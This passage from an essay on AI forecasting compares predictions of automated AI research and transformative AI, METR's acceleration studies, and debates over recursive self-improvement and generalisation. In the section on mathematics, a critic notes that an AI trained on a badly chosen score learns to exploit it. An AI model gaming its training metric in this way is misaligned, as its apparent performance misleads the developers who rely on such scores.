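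| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three by November 2027 |
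| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | Software-only explosion | 10 to 20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less in their probabilities than their medians suggest. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but their probabilities of an intelligence explosion differ by about 40 percentage points. Someone who doubts that an explosion will happen soon has to spread the remaining probability over decades of slower progress, which makes their median much later. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

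All these people follow AI closely, and most of them revised their views in the same few weeks. Tadepalli thinks they are updating too quickly and that their updates are suspiciously one-sided. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the updates but says many of these people are only now making changes they should have made months ago.

A survey gives some idea of how unusual these expectations are. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could do at least four fifths of their current work by then. Neither milestone is AGI, since an AI could make a great discovery in one field and be useless in another.

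In August 2025, before the recent speed-up, METR (2025) published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding forecasting records. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the old pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

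Both groups then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median moved only slightly, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. So most of the disagreement about acceleration came from different expectations of how capable AI would become. A larger disagreement remained over what acceleration would lead to. The experts generally assumed that progress at triple speed would bring AGI, but the superforecasters were split.

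The question is still open. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so a pace that stayed at double the old one would not be enough. A pace that rose evenly from double to four times the old one over 2027 and 2028 would be just about enough. The panel was very small, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

### Whether AI research will go the way of mathematics

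Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 the models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Patel's general claim that AI overtakes the best people within a few years wherever it can practise thousands of times and a computer can check the answers. Patel argues that AI research meets these conditions because a new training method either produces a better model or doesn't.

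The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has mostly learned to prove things and has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that the gap matters less in AI research, because an AI company just wants methods that work and would gladly pay for a long list of them. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them.

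He also thinks someone persistent enough could develop many such methods by combining existing ideas. His example is the Transformer, published in 2017. Researchers were already using attention, its central mechanism, before then, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the design two years earlier.

This is a good argument for expecting a lot more progress from AI that can't invent anything fundamental. Its weak point is the cost of checking results. A computer can check a formal proof for almost nothing, but checking a training method means training a model. In Epoch AI's October test, each attempt to find a new method used 3,000 hours of GPU time. At \$2 an hour, a thousand practice attempts would cost \$6 million, which a leading company can easily afford. If an idea has to work at a hundred times that scale before anyone can trust it, the same practice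 would cost \$600 million. AI research may therefore follow mathematics quickly in small experiments but much more slowly in full-scale ones.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that somebody has to define a score before an AI can improve it, and that an AI trained on a badly chosen score learns to exploit it. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into reliable scores is most of the work of building AGI. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists several scores that Patel thinks would be hard to exploit, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

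These are reasonable measures of learning ability, but they don't show whether a model that learns games quickly will also give good legal advice. To find that out, a company needs somebody who can recognise good legal advice.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. But he estimates from the best current data that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

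This can be read to mean that each gain in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further gain only 10 to 20% as large, which produces an even smaller one, and so on. Together, the follow-on gains add 11 to 25% to the original gain. If each gain were 50% as large as the one before, the total would be double the original. At 100%, successive gains would not shrink, and an explosion would become possible.

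METR's estimate suggests a stronger loop. If AI help makes progress 1.7 times as fast and that speed-up lasts, each gain must lead to a further one about 41% as large. The loop would then need to be 2.4 times stronger to reach 100%, rather than five to ten times. But METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, the 41% falls to about 19%, at the upper end of Naam's range. METR's measurement is too uncertain to rule out either view.

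Smith lists the main reasons for Naam's scepticism:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research.
- Each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money.
- Progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

Later evidence counts against the last of these. Naam published the essay on 27 September, and METR's November report is fairly good evidence of acceleration, at least at one company and on tasks with checkable results. Naam warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

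The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make an argument that holds up better against the new data. According to Smith, they agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. An explosion is still possible, because it depends on whether the returns to software research, $r$, are above 1, and we can't tell that from existing data.

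Smith also doubts that the question of whether an intelligence explosion will happen matters as much as people think. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI will probably soon be far better than people at most or all things either way.

### From AI research to every other field

Even a strong feedback loop might improve AI mainly at AI research. Tadepalli points out that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, while people who expect AGI to take decades usually doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. The report gives someone who thought last year that this step would be slow no reason to change their mind. This objection directly challenges the AI Futures Project's odds for TED-AI, which the group revised substantially because of the same report.

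The argument for a slow step has four premises:

1. A SAR is better than people at AI research but may be mediocre at everything else.
2. To master another field, an AI needs problems from that field and some way of learning which solutions work.
3. In many fields, these come only from the outside world, for example from patients, customers or laboratory experiments, and they come slowly.
4. Cleverer training methods can't make up for most of what is missing.

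If all four are true, the time it takes to get the necessary experience from the real world limits how soon TED-AI can arrive. Reed (2026) holds a strong version of this view in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks an AI could learn to be good at everything only from problems that come from slow, expensive contact with the real world.

A SAR can be narrow by definition, and Patel goes further. He says current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6, which he credits with solving Millennium Prize problems, can't do his video editor's job. But he thinks narrow work on AI produces general improvements. Google's researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and it also proved good at writing text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming and became useful in many other areas. GPT-6 is still narrow, but it does nearly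 everything far better than GPT-3 did. If automated research made that much progress in a single year, Patel expects the resulting AI to be about as general as a person.

The comparison with GPT-3 has two weaknesses. First, progress since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 came partly from using far more computing power. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises about 16,000-fold in six years. To repeat the whole gain in one year, a company would have to replace most of that increase with better software. Second, if six years of progress left AI unable to edit videos, another six years' worth could leave gaps too.

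The need for problems and feedback is hard to deny, but other fields may not have to supply much of either. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because most of the improvement in the data came from better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can develop without knowing medicine or law. An automated researcher could presumably develop them too.

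The study is good evidence about pretraining but much weaker evidence about later training, where companies use examples and practice tasks written by experts in each field. It also relied on public datasets, so it can't show how much private data from users and specialists has contributed.

How quickly an AI can gain experience from the outside world depends on the field and the milestone. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI concerns remote jobs. Much remote work leaves records that an AI can study, and thousands of copies can try different jobs at once. Biology is harder because experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells' own processes, and choosing the next experiment is a cognitive task even if a person does the lab work.

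The biggest disagreement is over whether better training methods can replace experience. Kokotajlo thinks AI's need for enormous amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is automated, leaving systems that can learn from any kind of experience as flexibly as people do. Such learning is possible, since a doctor becomes an expert after seeing far fewer examples than a language model needs, but that doesn't mean a SAR would discover how to do it within months. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers will hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate.

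Suppose a SAR arrives at the start of July 2027, when TED-AI is still three years away at the old pace of progress. If the SAR makes everything go ten times as fast except the part that has to wait for experience from the outside world, even a small part of this kind is enough to change the forecast.

| Share that has to wait | Time from SAR to TED-AI | Arrival of TED-AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 months | October 2027 |
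| 5% | 5 months | December 2027 |
| 20% | 10 months | May 2028 |
| 50% | 20 months | February 2029 |

TED-AI arrives before 2028 only if less than about 7% of the remaining progress has to wait for the outside world. An even faster SAR helps little, because at a share of 20% the waiting alone takes seven months. The odds of TED-AI in 2027 are therefore much less robust than the odds of a SAR. Even if the share is half, TED-AI arrives in early 2029, more than a decade before Erdil's median for full automation. The step from a SAR to TED-AI would take decades only if some essential experience were very slow to collect, or if the step required much more than three years of progress.
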